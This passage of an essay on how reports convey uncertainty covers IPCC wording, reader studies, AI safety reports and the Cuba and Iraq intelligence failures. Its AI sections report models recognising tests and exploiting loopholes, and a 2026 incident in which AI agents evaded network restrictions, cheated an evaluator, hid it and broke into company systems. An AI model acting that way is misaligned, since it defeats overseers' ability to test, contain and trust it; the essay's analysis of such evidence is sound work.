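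FiveThirtyEight then published a response by Kerry Emanuel, who studies hurricanes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Emanuel argued that disaster records are too short and too variable to reliably show a trend even if one exists, and that people should also use what they know about the physics. He gave the example of people who learn that the number of bears in a forest has doubled, and argued that nobody sensible would wait for a significant rise in maulings before taking more care there.

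This is an argument about statistical power, and Pielke made part of it himself. He wrote that, according to climate models, changes in the most damaging kinds of weather would not show up in the statistics for decades. If so, a flat record is almost as probable when storms are getting worse as when they are not, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Pielke's main claim, that disasters cost more largely because there is more property to destroy, may still be right, and it doesn't depend on storms having stayed the same.

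Readers can take "low confidence" as a denial for much the same reason that they hear "I don't think it will rain" as a prediction that it won't. They easily turn "we have low confidence that floods have increased" into "we are not confident that they have", and then into "we don't think they have".

### The sea-level range that left out the ice

The IPCC's 2007 report projected that sea level would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s, compared with the 1980s and 1990s. This range ran from the low end of the projection for the lowest-emissions scenario to the high end of the projection for the highest-emissions scenario.

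These figures left out rapid future changes in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, which could matter more than anything they included. The ice sheets slide slowly towards the sea, and in the years before the report, scientists had seen some glaciers speed up sharply, in a way that their models could not reproduce. The report included ice flow at the rates observed from 1993 to 2003 but left out any rapid changes after that because there was no published basis for quantifying them. According to the report, if the contribution from ice flow grew in line with temperature, it would add 0.1 to 0.2 metres to the upper figures, raising the highest from 0.59 to almost 0.8 metres. Larger values were possible, but the ice was too poorly understood for the report to give a best estimate or an upper bound.

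The heading above the figures in the summary's table stated that they excluded rapid changes in ice flow, but many readers still took 0.59 metres as the most that the IPCC thought possible. Because the 2001 report had given a range of 0.09 to 0.88 metres, some newspapers reported that the IPCC had lowered its forecast. But the two reports treated uncertainty differently, and the 2007 authors noted that the 2001 ranges would have been similar to theirs if the earlier report had used the same method.

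Leaving out the ice was defensible, since any figure would have been close to a guess, but the IPCC had in effect treated an unknown quantity as zero in the one place most readers would look. A range appears to cover everything that could happen, and people copied the two numbers into articles and planning documents without the heading. In practice, the omission affected only the upper end of the range, because nobody feared that the ice would make the sea rise much less than projected.

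Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues used this as an example in *The Limits of Consensus*, a 2007 article in *Science*. They argued that a group seeking consensus tends to leave out what nobody understands well, though this may matter most to a government. In the 2010 guidance, Mastrandrea and colleagues partly address this concern by encouraging authors to describe the extremes of what could happen, in words if they have no numbers, because an improbable outcome can still have very large effects.

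By 2013 the IPCC could include some rapid ice flow in its range, which rose to 0.52 to 0.98 metres by 2100 for the highest emissions. The 2013 report added that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could raise the sea substantially above that range, though probably by no more than several tenths of a metre this century, with medium confidence in that limit. The 2021 report gave a likely range of 0.63 to 1.01 metres for very high emissions. It added that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 under those emissions "cannot be ruled out", with low confidence, because of deep uncertainty about how ice sheets behave. The summary's graph shows this possibility as a dashed line far above the shaded likely range.

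"Cannot be ruled out" is usually a weak phrase, since almost nothing can be ruled out. The IPCC's 2021 report made it useful by adding a height, a date, an emissions scenario, a confidence level and a reason. Someone building a beach café could plan for the likely range, while someone choosing a site for a nuclear power station could ask what would happen at 2 metres. A reader might still wrongly report that the IPCC expects 2 metres. The IPCC's sentence also gives no probability, so the power station's planners have to decide how much to spend on protection without knowing whether the chance is 10% or 0.1%.

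### What readers make of the words

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether people understand the IPCC's likelihood terms as intended. They recruited 223 volunteers aged 18 to 71 from around the University of Illinois, 60% of them students. Each volunteer read 13 sentences from the 2007 report, a few of them altered, and used a slider to estimate the probability each sentence was meant to convey. They also gave the lowest and highest probabilities it could have been meant to convey.

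A control group of 65 saw only the sentences. Another 67 could open the IPCC's table of terms at any time by clicking a button. The remaining 91 saw a numerical range printed beside the term in every sentence, which was the official range for some participants and a narrower range within it for others.

| Term | IPCC meaning | Median estimate, no numbers in the sentence | Median estimate, numbers in the sentence |
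|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers took all the extreme terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the official definitions. A quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The typical reader put "very unlikely" at 33%, which is more than three times the official maximum and no lower than they put "unlikely". Even among those who could look up the table, 52% gave a range for "very unlikely" that lay entirely outside the official one, compared with 27% for "very likely". Some of this shift may come from people who were guessing, but real readers who guess will be misled too.

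Printing the numbers helped modestly, reducing the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%. Readers also gave narrower ranges when the printed range was narrower. For "very likely", the gap between their lowest and highest values averaged 23 points with the official range and 11 points with the narrower one. Budescu (2016) later proposed to an IPCC meeting that authors be allowed to print a narrower range when their data justify one, such as 65–75% for a particular use of "likely".

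In 2014, Budescu and other colleagues confirmed the pattern outside Illinois with a much larger study in 24 countries and 17 languages. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that only 27% of about 10,000 people interpreted the terms as the IPCC does, and that this rose only to 40% when numbers accompanied them. *Lost in translation*, a separate comparison, found that British readers' interpretations differed somewhat from the official meanings and Chinese readers' interpretations differed much more.

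IPCC authors disagreed about how to respond to the study. Verma, Howgego and Padma quote Shreekant Gupta, who coordinated a chapter on risk and uncertainty, as saying that the IPCC "would do well to consider the study carefully". N. H. Ravindranath, who helped to draft a summary for policymakers, saw no reason to change the terms, because officials from 195 countries had attended the launch without seriously objecting to them. But officials who misunderstood the terms without realizing it would have had no reason to object. The lack of serious objections is itself a null result, and it would probably have occurred whether or not the officials understood the terms. The 2021 report still explained the percentages in a footnote.

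Readers have more trouble with negative terms such as "unlikely", which are the terms authors need most when they report that a danger is small. *Never Say 'Not'*, a 2012 reanalysis of the Illinois data by Michael Smithson, Budescu and colleagues, found that readers strayed further from the intended probabilities, and disagreed more with one another, when the wording was negative. This may be because the researchers had created several of the negative sentences by reversing positive ones, which produced tangles such as "it is very unlikely that hot extremes… will not continue to become more frequent". However, Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, and one of the "very unlikely" sentences was a straightforward IPCC statement about ocean currents.

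Negative terms also affect people's decisions even when they understand the probability. In a 1999 experiment, Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun described a possible treatment for migraine. People were much more willing to recommend it when told there was "some possibility" it would help than when told this was "quite uncertain", although both phrases suggested a chance of about a third. The positive phrase directs attention to reasons why the treatment might work, and the negative one to reasons why it might not. Marie Juanchich and colleagues reported in 2025 that readers also think scientists agree less about a climate outcome when it is described as "unlikely" than when it is described as having "a small probability".

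Government officials who read "a catastrophe is very unlikely" may overestimate its probability and still prepare too little, because the phrase leads them to think of reasons not to worry.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments that met at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 asked for a report on AI similar to the IPCC's reports on climate change. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. They describe an "evidence dilemma" that arises because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, but waiting may leave people unprotected.

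The International AI Safety Report promises to point out gaps in what is known, and often does so right beside a finding. For instance, it says that people's use of AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are "remains limited". In IPCC terms, that would be robust evidence that the harms exist and limited evidence about their size, but readers can understand the distinction without those terms.

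But Bengio and colleagues don't appear to use a calibrated scale. Their account of the report's scope and methods defines no levels of likelihood or confidence, and the table of contents lists no guide to such terms. They rely on ordinary words such as "could", "plausible" and "uncertain", which work better for some findings than for others.

The International AI Safety Report says that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards after testing before release "could not rule out the possibility" that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. AI companies use the same phrase in their own reports. It would be accurate if testers had seen worrying signs, and equally accurate if they had run a few weak tests and learned almost nothing. The IPCC's sentence about 2 metres of sea-level rise uses the same verb but gives a size and a confidence level.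 In the AI report's sentence, "meaningfully" is the only indication of size, and there are no ratings of evidence or agreement. The IPCC's 2010 guidance would have required at least those two ratings and an explanation of them.

The International AI Safety Report does better with safety tests, because it explains why clean results deserve less trust. It says that more models can now tell a test from real use, and more of them exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities "could go undetected". Suppose a test would catch 90% of dangerous models, and a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. As in the earlier example, a clean result lowers that chance to 2.4%. If half of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well, the test catches only 45% of dangerous models, and a clean result lowers the chance only to 12%.

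The authors give no indication of whether "half" is realistic. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise rating a cause and its effect separately when a finding depends on both. The evidence that models recognise tests may well be stronger than the evidence that this recognition has concealed a dangerous ability, and separate ratings would have shown the difference.

The forecast for 2030 is the vaguest. Bengio and colleagues consider it "plausible" that progress will slow or stop, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. These cover nearly every possible outcome, so the forecast can hardly be wrong. It is still of some use because they name what could cause each outcome, such as shortages of data or energy for a slowdown and AI that speeds up AI research for an acceleration. The IPCC has a very similar rule for a poorly understood quantity, which is to give no confidence level and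 explain what the quantity depends on. But "plausible" can mean a 5% chance or a 60% chance, and a government would prepare differently for each. Bengio and colleagues could have been more specific, since he writes in the foreword that they drew on scenarios and forecasts from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Forecasting Research Institute.

Under the procedures summarised in the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety*, the report should acknowledge where experts disagree and why. An "agreement" rating for each finding would have been a compact way to do this.

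### The UN's scientific panel

The United Nations now has its own such body, with 40 members from around the world. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report in July. Its "Evidence gaps" section lists areas where the panel "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". The report again seems to have no calibrated scale. It represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point, so readers cannot tell which findings all 40 accept and which barely had enough support to be included.

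The list of gaps mixes different kinds of ignorance. On chemical and biological attacks, the panel writes that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed, but that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. When the direction of an effect is known but not its size, as here, IPCC authors should state their confidence in the direction and explain it. On jobs, studies conflict. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by about 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. Both topics are listed as "gaps", although the first calls for better measurements and the second for an explanation of why the measurements differ.

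The panel also warns that weak economic effects today "do not rule out large future ones", because firms must spend time and money on training, data and reorganisation before a new technology raises their output, as they did with earlier technologies. If that is right, the first few years would show small effects whether the eventual effect is large or small. But the argument needs a time limit, because otherwise someone could repeat it indefinitely. The panel doesn't say how long weak effects would have to continue before they counted as evidence against large future ones.

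The report is much clearer about one large omission. It does not cover autonomous weapons because the General Assembly restricted the panel to non-military matters, and the panel explains this in a separate section. A reader who noticed only that weapons were missing from the list of risks could make the same mistake as readers of the 2007 sea-level range.

In the press release, as quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This statement is hard to use because it would be true whether the chance of such harm were one in a million or one in two. The Express Tribune ran a Reuters story under the headline *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). The headline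 is fair, because the panel's own summary states that the gap between AI's abilities and the management of its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The Jerusalem Post's headline was *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*. Someone seems to have run together "science" and "catastrophic harm" from Bengio's sentence, which was not about harm to science.

In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a shorter brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, about an incident earlier in the year. AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two companies stopped them. The panel writes in the brief's summary that it does not estimate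 how probable a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It adds that stopping these agents does not demonstrate that people will keep control of more capable ones.

In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not predict that people will seriously lose control of AI, but it doesn't treat its uncertainty as a sign that they will keep control either. This is the best-worded finding in any of these AI documents because it rules out both likely misreadings in a single sentence. However, it lacks ratings of evidence and agreement. The press release also says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", and readers can't tell whether that is a firm finding or a figure of speech.

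The two AI reports share people and sources, so they should not be counted as independent support for each other. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel, and at least two other people advised on the former and sit on the latter. The panel also cites the *International AI Safety Report* several times, including for the evidence dilemma. Mastrandrea and colleagues say evidence is generally most robust when several independent lines of it point the same way. If the panel had rated its evidence, it would have had to ask how independent the two reports were.

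### Whether to copy the IPCC

The most obvious objection to using the IPCC's scale for AI is that AI changes too quickly. Climate scientists can rate a finding and expect it to hold, roughly, until the next report. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of the software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks become between three and eight times as long in a year. "High confidence that AI cannot do this" could be correct when written and false by the time a minister reads it. According to the United Nations transcript of the panel's launch, a speaker said that the members had written their report in about a month and a half. Its figures ran to May, which by 1 July already felt "like a while ago".

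That is a good reason to date every rating and name the tested models beside it, but a weaker reason to omit ratings, since an unrated finding goes out of date just as fast. A panel can also publish between its main reports. The UN panel's brief appeared within about two months of the end of the incident. Its next annual report will inform a meeting in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

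Low agreement raises a different worry. If experts disagree about most of the important questions, authors who followed the IPCC's rules would repeatedly write "limited evidence, low agreement", and readers might stop noticing it. Worse, a committee under pressure to produce a rating may settle on a middling one that few of its members believe. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge and become overconfident, and they suggest that each author write down a private estimate before any discussion. AI panels could do this and publish the range of estimates. A statement such as "Our 40 members' estimates ran from 1% to 60%" would be more useful to a government than "plausible" or a consensus figure of 20%.

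The ratings would vary by topic. Employment might get "medium evidence, low agreement", because there are several studies and they conflict, while the size of the biological risk might get "limited evidence". Governments could see which questions need more research and whether a rating had changed since the previous edition. Disagreement among AI experts is a reason to use the evidence and agreement ratings, because they were designed for subjects that people don't yet understand.

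Budescu's readers, however, misunderstood the likelihood words even with the numbers alongside. The official meaning of "unlikely" is also badly suited to catastrophes, because an author who thought AI had a 30% chance of causing one could correctly call it "unlikely" on this scale. AI panels should print the probability when they have one, as Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer when there is enough information, and avoid words that imply a probability when they don't.

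## Intelligence analysis: Cuba in 1962 and Iraq in 2002

Governments hide weapons from one another, so an intelligence analyst who finds nothing has to consider whether someone concealed the evidence. American analysts have made two famous mistakes about this, in opposite directions. In September 1962, they thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, just as the missiles were arriving. In October 2002, they thought Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones, when it had no such stockpiles and no nuclear programme.

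### What the search of Cuba could have found

In the summer of 1962, Soviet ships began taking large amounts of military equipment to Cuba. On 19 September, the US intelligence agencies issued a joint assessment, the Special National Intelligence Estimate *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (CIA, 1962). They concluded that the Soviets mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. They judged that medium-range missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but that putting them there would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". On 14 October, a U-2 spy plane photographed missile sites near San Cristóbal in western Cuba.

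Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA office that drafted the estimate, defended it in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), published in a secret CIA journal. He wrote that his analysts had seen no sign that the Soviets had decided to send missiles or were moving them into place. The CIA's inspector general later reviewed more than a thousand reports from people in Cuba and found eight that might have referred to such weapons. Kent thought that two or three of these should have made analysts stop and think, but none of them arrived before 19 September. Reports from the ground were also full of false alarms, which aerial photographs had repeatedly disproved.

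The photographs were thus the only good test, and the White House had just restricted the flights that took them. Holland (2005), in *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, explains that U-2s had been flying the length of Cuba twice a month. On 29 August one of them photographed SA-2 anti-aircraft missiles, the type that had brought down a U-2 over the Soviet Union in 1960. On 9 September another U-2 failed to return from a flight over China. The next day, Secretary of State Dean Rusk and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, persuaded the CIA to replace its next long flight over Cuba with four cautious ones, two over international waters and two that would briefly cross central and eastern Cuba. The four flights took until 7 October because it was hurricane season and the CIA cancelled flights when it expected more than 25% cloud. Nobody photographed the area around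 San Cristóbal for 45 days.

According to Holland, recognisable missile equipment reached that area on 17 or 18 September. Even perfect photographs from the week before would have shown no missiles there, so when the agencies issued their estimate, they could infer almost nothing about Soviet plans from the lack of photographic evidence.

Flights over the whole island could have given analysts much more information by early October. Heitchue (2022) notes that the Soviets did not try to conceal the sites from aircraft. If an analyst had put the chance of missiles at 10%, and these flights had a 90% chance of finding any that were there, finding nothing would have lowered the analyst's estimate to about 1%. If the four cautious flights had only a 5% chance of finding them, the estimate would have fallen to 9.5%.

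But officials treated these flights as reassuring. They cited the photographs to rebut critics in Congress, and influential newspaper columnists described the surveillance as "elaborate" or "total". On 17 September, a week after helping to restrict the flights, Rusk told senators that the government had "very firm information indeed" about missile sites.

*Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18* indicates that senior officials knew the Soviets might be able to hide developments once the SA-2s were working. The estimate's conclusions, issued the next day, mention neither this nor the new limits on flights. The same day, the CIA's acting director, Marshall Carter, complained that without more photographs the president would not know when he had to act. Holland thinks the estimate made it harder for Carter to get the flights restored. Because analysts had judged missiles unlikely, looking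 for them seemed less urgent, and the lack of new evidence then gave nobody a reason to revise the judgment.

### Kent's defence

With so little direct evidence, Kent's analysts relied on how the Soviet Union had behaved in earlier crises, which was cautiously. They also assumed that its leaders knew how strongly Americans felt about Cuba. "We could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake," Kent wrote. He argued that no method can reliably predict when an opponent is about to do something foolish. Analysts could protect themselves by always warning of the worst case, but then officials would either stop listening or be frightened into bad decisions.

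Kent is right that one surprise doesn't prove an estimate was unreasonable, since events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. But the estimate's conclusions gave no odds, and Kent himself described the judgment as "unlikely" in one place and "highly unlikely" in another. By his own definitions, "unlikely" meant a chance of about one in four, and "highly unlikely" was presumably closer to the 7% he assigned to "almost certainly not". A president might well risk a spy plane to check a one-in-four chance of nuclear missiles but hesitate at 7%, particularly since the CIA later put the odds of losing a U-2 over Cuba at one in six.

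Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, finds no sign in Kent's article that anyone checked whether the Soviets understood American anger about Castro, although the estimate depended on their understanding it. Smith also describes a criticism that the analysts asked the right question but dismissed the right answer because too little evidence supported it. The lack of evidence would have justified dismissing that answer only if someone had been in a position to collect the evidence.

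John McCone, the CIA's director, had suspected since August that nuclear missiles were coming. He thought the Soviets were installing SA-2s to stop American planes from seeing something. This was a weak argument, because the Soviets had given SA-2s to other friendly countries without sending nuclear missiles after them. (The SA-2s in Cuba were actually meant to protect the nuclear missiles from air attack.) McCone had a much stronger case on 4 October, when he took a map of the unphotographed areas to a meeting of senior officials. According to his record of the meeting, the CIA "did not know, nor could advise, whether an offensive capability was being created". This reported the lack of evidence much more clearly than the estimate had, because McCone explained that nobody had looked at those areas.

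### How Iraq's weapons became impossible to disprove

American analysts had learned from Iraq not to trust a search that found nothing. In November 1990, they had not detected a coordinated Iraqi nuclear weapons programme, so they thought Iraq probably would not have a bomb until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War in 1991, they discovered that Iraq had been working on several ways to enrich uranium and had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone expected.

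They then applied this lesson too strongly. In 2004, President George W. Bush appointed a commission to find out why the agencies had been wrong about Iraq. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005) describes how analysts "shifted the burden of proof", so that they needed evidence that Iraq did *not* have weapons of mass destruction. Some began to treat the absence of evidence as a sign of Iraq's skill at deceiving them. Nuclear analysts told the commission that only a reliable and very well-placed source could have convinced them that Iraq was not restarting its programme. Probably only six or seven senior officials knew that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, had decided to stop, so the analysts were very unlikely to find such a source even if Iraq had no programme.

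Several informants said before the war that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but intelligence officers tended to dismiss this as disinformation. When satellite pictures contradicted Curveball, an informant who had invented stories about mobile biological weapons laboratories, analysts blamed Iraqi deception. In twelve years, the agencies produced no paper on whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons.

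The Iraq analysts also misread some of their positive evidence. The number of satellite imaging operations aimed at suspected weapons sites more than doubled from 2001 to 2002, and analysts who didn't know this took the extra pictures of activity to mean that activity had increased.

The commission faulted the analysts for never considering that Iraq's weapons might be gone and for not telling officials how little evidence they had. It did not blame them for starting from the idea that Iraq still had weapons, since Iraq had used them and had deceived inspectors before. It also did not think they could easily have concluded that the weapons were gone. In the October 2002 estimate, the analysts did admit to having "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical stockpile, but they still put it at up to 500 tons, largely because Iraq's accounts of its old weapons didn't add up. Officials then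 made matters worse. The Arms Control Association notes that the president and others made definite public statements despite the estimate's many caveats.

In Britain, Lord Butler's 2004 review of the intelligence found a similar overreaction to past mistakes and warned that worst-case estimates could lose their caveats and become accepted wisdom. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months without finding any such stockpiles or programmes. Butler's committee was surprised that nobody formally reassessed the intelligence as these results came in.

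The same thing puzzled the political scientist Robert Jervis, who points out in *The mother of all post-mortems* (2017) that Saddam was cooperating with the inspectors in the last month before the war and they still found no programmes. His explanation is that American intelligence officers realised by the end of 2002 that the United States would go to war whatever they wrote, and stopped doing serious, unbiased work. For Britain, he offers this only as a conjecture. The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had influenced the American assessments, but an analyst could give up without being pressured.

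Jervis also thinks that more inspections could never have proved that Iraq had disarmed. That is true, but they could have made that conclusion much more probable. He warns anyone who judges these cases afterwards that, if Saddam had turned out to have weapons, few people would have noticed that the analysts had been too certain or had failed to examine their assumptions.

### When "they are hiding it" is a fair explanation

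Concealment affects the likelihood ratio of a failed search, so its effect can be calculated. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that Iraq has weapons and thinks inspectors would find them only 40% of the time, because Iraq hides them well. When the inspectors find nothing, the analyst should be 71% sure. If Iraq's concealment were perfect, the analyst should stay at 80%. Skill at hiding things is a reason to lower the estimate by less, or not at all, but never to raise it, just as the lack of sabotage in 1942 was not a reason to believe more firmly in a fifth column.

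Many weak searches can add up to a strong one. If Iraq had weapons and each of ten independent inspections had a 20% chance of finding them, all ten would fail only 11% of the time. Ten failures would therefore lower the analyst's probability that Iraq had weapons from 80% to 30%. But if Iraq kept everything in one place that inspectors never visited, all ten would fail for the same reason, and the tenth would add almost no evidence to the first. The analysts needed to work out where the 700 inspections in Iraq fell between these extremes.

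Iraq's obstruction of inspectors was also evidence that it had weapons, but it was easy to overrate. Wirtz, an intelligence scholar quoted by Defense Media Network, says analysts saw that obstruction was doing Saddam serious political harm and thought no rational leader would accept that for nothing. If a ruler with weapons would obstruct inspectors 90% of the time and a ruler without them only 10% of the time, obstruction has a likelihood ratio of 9 and would raise a 50% probability that Iraq had weapons to 90%. But Saddam was afraid that thorough inspections would show Iran how weak he was. If rulers without weapons who have that fear obstruct inspectors 60% of the time, the ratio is only 1.5 and the probability rises from 50% to 60%. At least one informant had told the CIA before the war that Iraq could never admit to having no weapons, because doing so would be like committing suicide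 in the Middle East.

The most disputed evidence was a set of aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most agencies thought the tubes were for uranium-enrichment centrifuges, while Iraq said they were for rockets. Iraq would have said this whether or not it was true, so analysts could reasonably have ignored it. Instead they called it a "cover story" and counted it as evidence for centrifuges.

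But the tubes were also the same size and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. An analyst could not ignore this in the same way. If tubes bought for rockets would match the old ones 90% of the time and tubes bought for centrifuges only 5% of the time, the match should lower the probability that the tubes were for centrifuges from 80% to 18%. Iraq might have bought less suitable tubes as a disguise, but that claim would need separate evidence. The WMD Commission concluded that the analysts' theory "almost could not be disproved" because they treated evidence both for and against it as support.

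McCone also believed that an enemy was hiding something, but his belief was easy to test. He kept asking for a flight over western Cuba, which would probably find missiles if he was right. The nuclear analysts in 2002 could name only one thing that would have changed their minds, and they had almost no chance of getting it. It is useful to distinguish suspicions by how easily they can be tested, including the suspicion that an AI model is underperforming on a test. A person who explains missing evidence by concealment should be able to say what would be hard to conceal, and should lower their estimate that something is hidden if a good search for it fails.

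### "A serious possibility"

In both cases, a clear account of how probable the danger was and how much the analysts knew would have served officials better. Kent had been trying to make statements of probability clearer since 1951. That March, his office reported that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds this meant. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls answering that he personally put the chance of an attack at about 65%. The official was startled, because he and his staff had understood the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow board members what odds they had had in mind. They had all approved the sentence, but their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

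Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart of five terms for probability. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" 75%, "chances about even" 50%, "probably not" 30% and "almost certainly not" 7%, each with a margin of 5 to 12 points. They reserved "possible" for important things whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned phrases such as "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility". Many colleagues laughed at the chart or ignored it. Some, whom Kent called the "poets", thought it gave language a false precision. Kent gave up the idea of printing it in every estimate.

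Kent noticed a problem with negative terms long before psychologists measured it in readers of climate reports. If an important danger has a 30% chance, he wrote, calling it "improbable" will probably sound more negative than the analyst intends. He also admitted that analysts were not allowed to say "it is impossible to estimate" something, because officials would ask what they were being paid for. His office once had to produce tables about nuclear weapons that the other side had not yet built. In case someone separated the tables from the warnings in the text, the office printed a red notice across them saying that they rested on assumptions and that nobody should use them without the full warnings. A similar notice would have been useful on the IPCC's 2007 sea-level table.

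In an early CIA survey, analysts and policy officials gave the odds they attached to various expressions. Both groups most often put "unlikely" at 20%, and about 80% of each group agreed to within ten points. For "serious possibility", the most common answer was 60% among analysts and 70% among policy officials, but only about half of each group came within ten points of their group's most common answer. Agreement was no higher for "possibly" and little higher for "we believe", which analysts use constantly.

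### The American and British scales

American agencies now have an official probability scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203, a set of standards for analysis whose current version dates from 2015. British analysts use the "probability yardstick" of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment.

| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
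| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The British scale has gaps between its ranges, which discourage analysts from arguing about whether a chance is 19% or 21%. It also includes "realistic possibility", the kind of phrase Kent wanted to ban, although it now has a definition. American analysts can use "unlikely" for a 45% chance, which British analysts should not do. The IPCC's "unlikely" covers another range, so a minister who reads all three kinds of report would have to remember which scale applies.

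Directive 203 also separates likelihood from confidence, as the IPCC does. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers might mix them up. They must explain what makes them uncertain, including gaps in their information. When a judgment depends on an assumption, they should state the assumption and explain what would follow if it were wrong. They should also consider alternative explanations and identify signs that would change their assessment.

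Under these rules, the Cuba estimate would have had to state its assumption that the Soviets understood American anger, and mention that the planes had stopped photographing western Cuba. The Iraq estimate would have had to discuss whether the weapons were gone. The conclusions might have been the same, but a reader could have seen that both estimates depended much more on the other government's past behavior than on anything analysts had recently observed.

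Intelligence agencies have sometimes given a confidence level without a likelihood. A critic in Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print*, discussing judgments about Iran, compares this to saying "plus or minus 3 percent" without giving the number it applies to.

### How people read the official terms

Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the American scale in 2019 with 924 people online. When participants read sentences containing only terms such as "very unlikely", their interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time on average. Printing the range in brackets after the term raised this to 66%, which still left a third of interpretations wrong. Letting people click to see the whole table, or hover over the term to see its range, made little difference. Budescu's team had found much the same with climate reports. A glossary at the back of a report is not much help if few readers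 look at it.

Analysts may do better to give probabilities as numbers alone. David Mandel and Daniel Irwin compared words, numbers and both together in a 2021 experiment with 1,202 people. Numbers conveyed the intended probability better than words did, and adding words to the numbers did not help further. In a review of the research that year, Mandeep Dhami and Mandel argued that intelligence agencies should use numbers.

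In practice, readers have trouble separating confidence from likelihood. In 2023, Irwin and Mandel reported two experiments, one with 481 people, including 41 intelligence analysts, and one with 624. The stated confidence level affected where people placed their probability estimates more than how wide a range they gave, although low confidence should make readers consider a wider range. The analysts also confused the two ideas, so the public's unfamiliarity with the directive is not the only cause.

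"Confidence" can mean several things. In a 2018 paper on analytic confidence, Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser distinguish how reliable the evidence is, how much reasonable people disagree, and how much the judgment might change with new information. National security professionals in their first experiment responded differently to each. Reporting how much the judgment might change would have been especially useful in September 1962, when a single reconnaissance flight could have overturned the estimate within weeks. It would have been a reason to send the plane even if missiles seemed very unlikely.

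In 2011, advisers to President Barack Obama put the probability that Osama bin Laden was in a particular house in Pakistan at between 40% and 95%. Obama reportedly called it a coin flip, though most of the estimates were higher than 50%. In an earlier study of the hunt for bin Laden, Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that Obama would have been better off with a single figure combining the estimates. In a separate study with Jennifer Lerner, they found that national security professionals who received probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. However, people who produced the estimates themselves were more overconfident when they used numbers. Analysts who switch to numbers will therefore need practice and feedback.

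### "Low confidence" in the news

The CIA's January 2025 assessment of the origin of the COVID-19 pandemic was difficult for the press to report. After years of not taking a side, the agency judged "with low confidence" that a research-related origin was more likely than natural transmission from animals, and added that both remained plausible.

The *New York Times* used the headline "C.I.A. Now Favors Lab Leak Theory to Explain Covid's Origins" and left the confidence level for the article. The Associated Press put the confidence level in its headline, reporting that the CIA believed the virus most likely came from a laboratory but "has low confidence in its own finding". Both headlines are defensible, but someone who saw only the first might think the CIA had more or less settled the question. Someone who saw only the second might think the CIA doubted what it had just announced, although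 "low confidence" officially refers to thin, fragmentary or questionable evidence.

The CIA's wording contributed to this. It put a confidence level and a comparison of likelihoods in one sentence, which Directive 203 seems to tell analysts to avoid. "More likely than" is also not one of the directive's terms. If research and nature are the only two possibilities, the phrase means anything above 50%, and nobody outside the agency could tell whether the analysts meant 51% or 75%.

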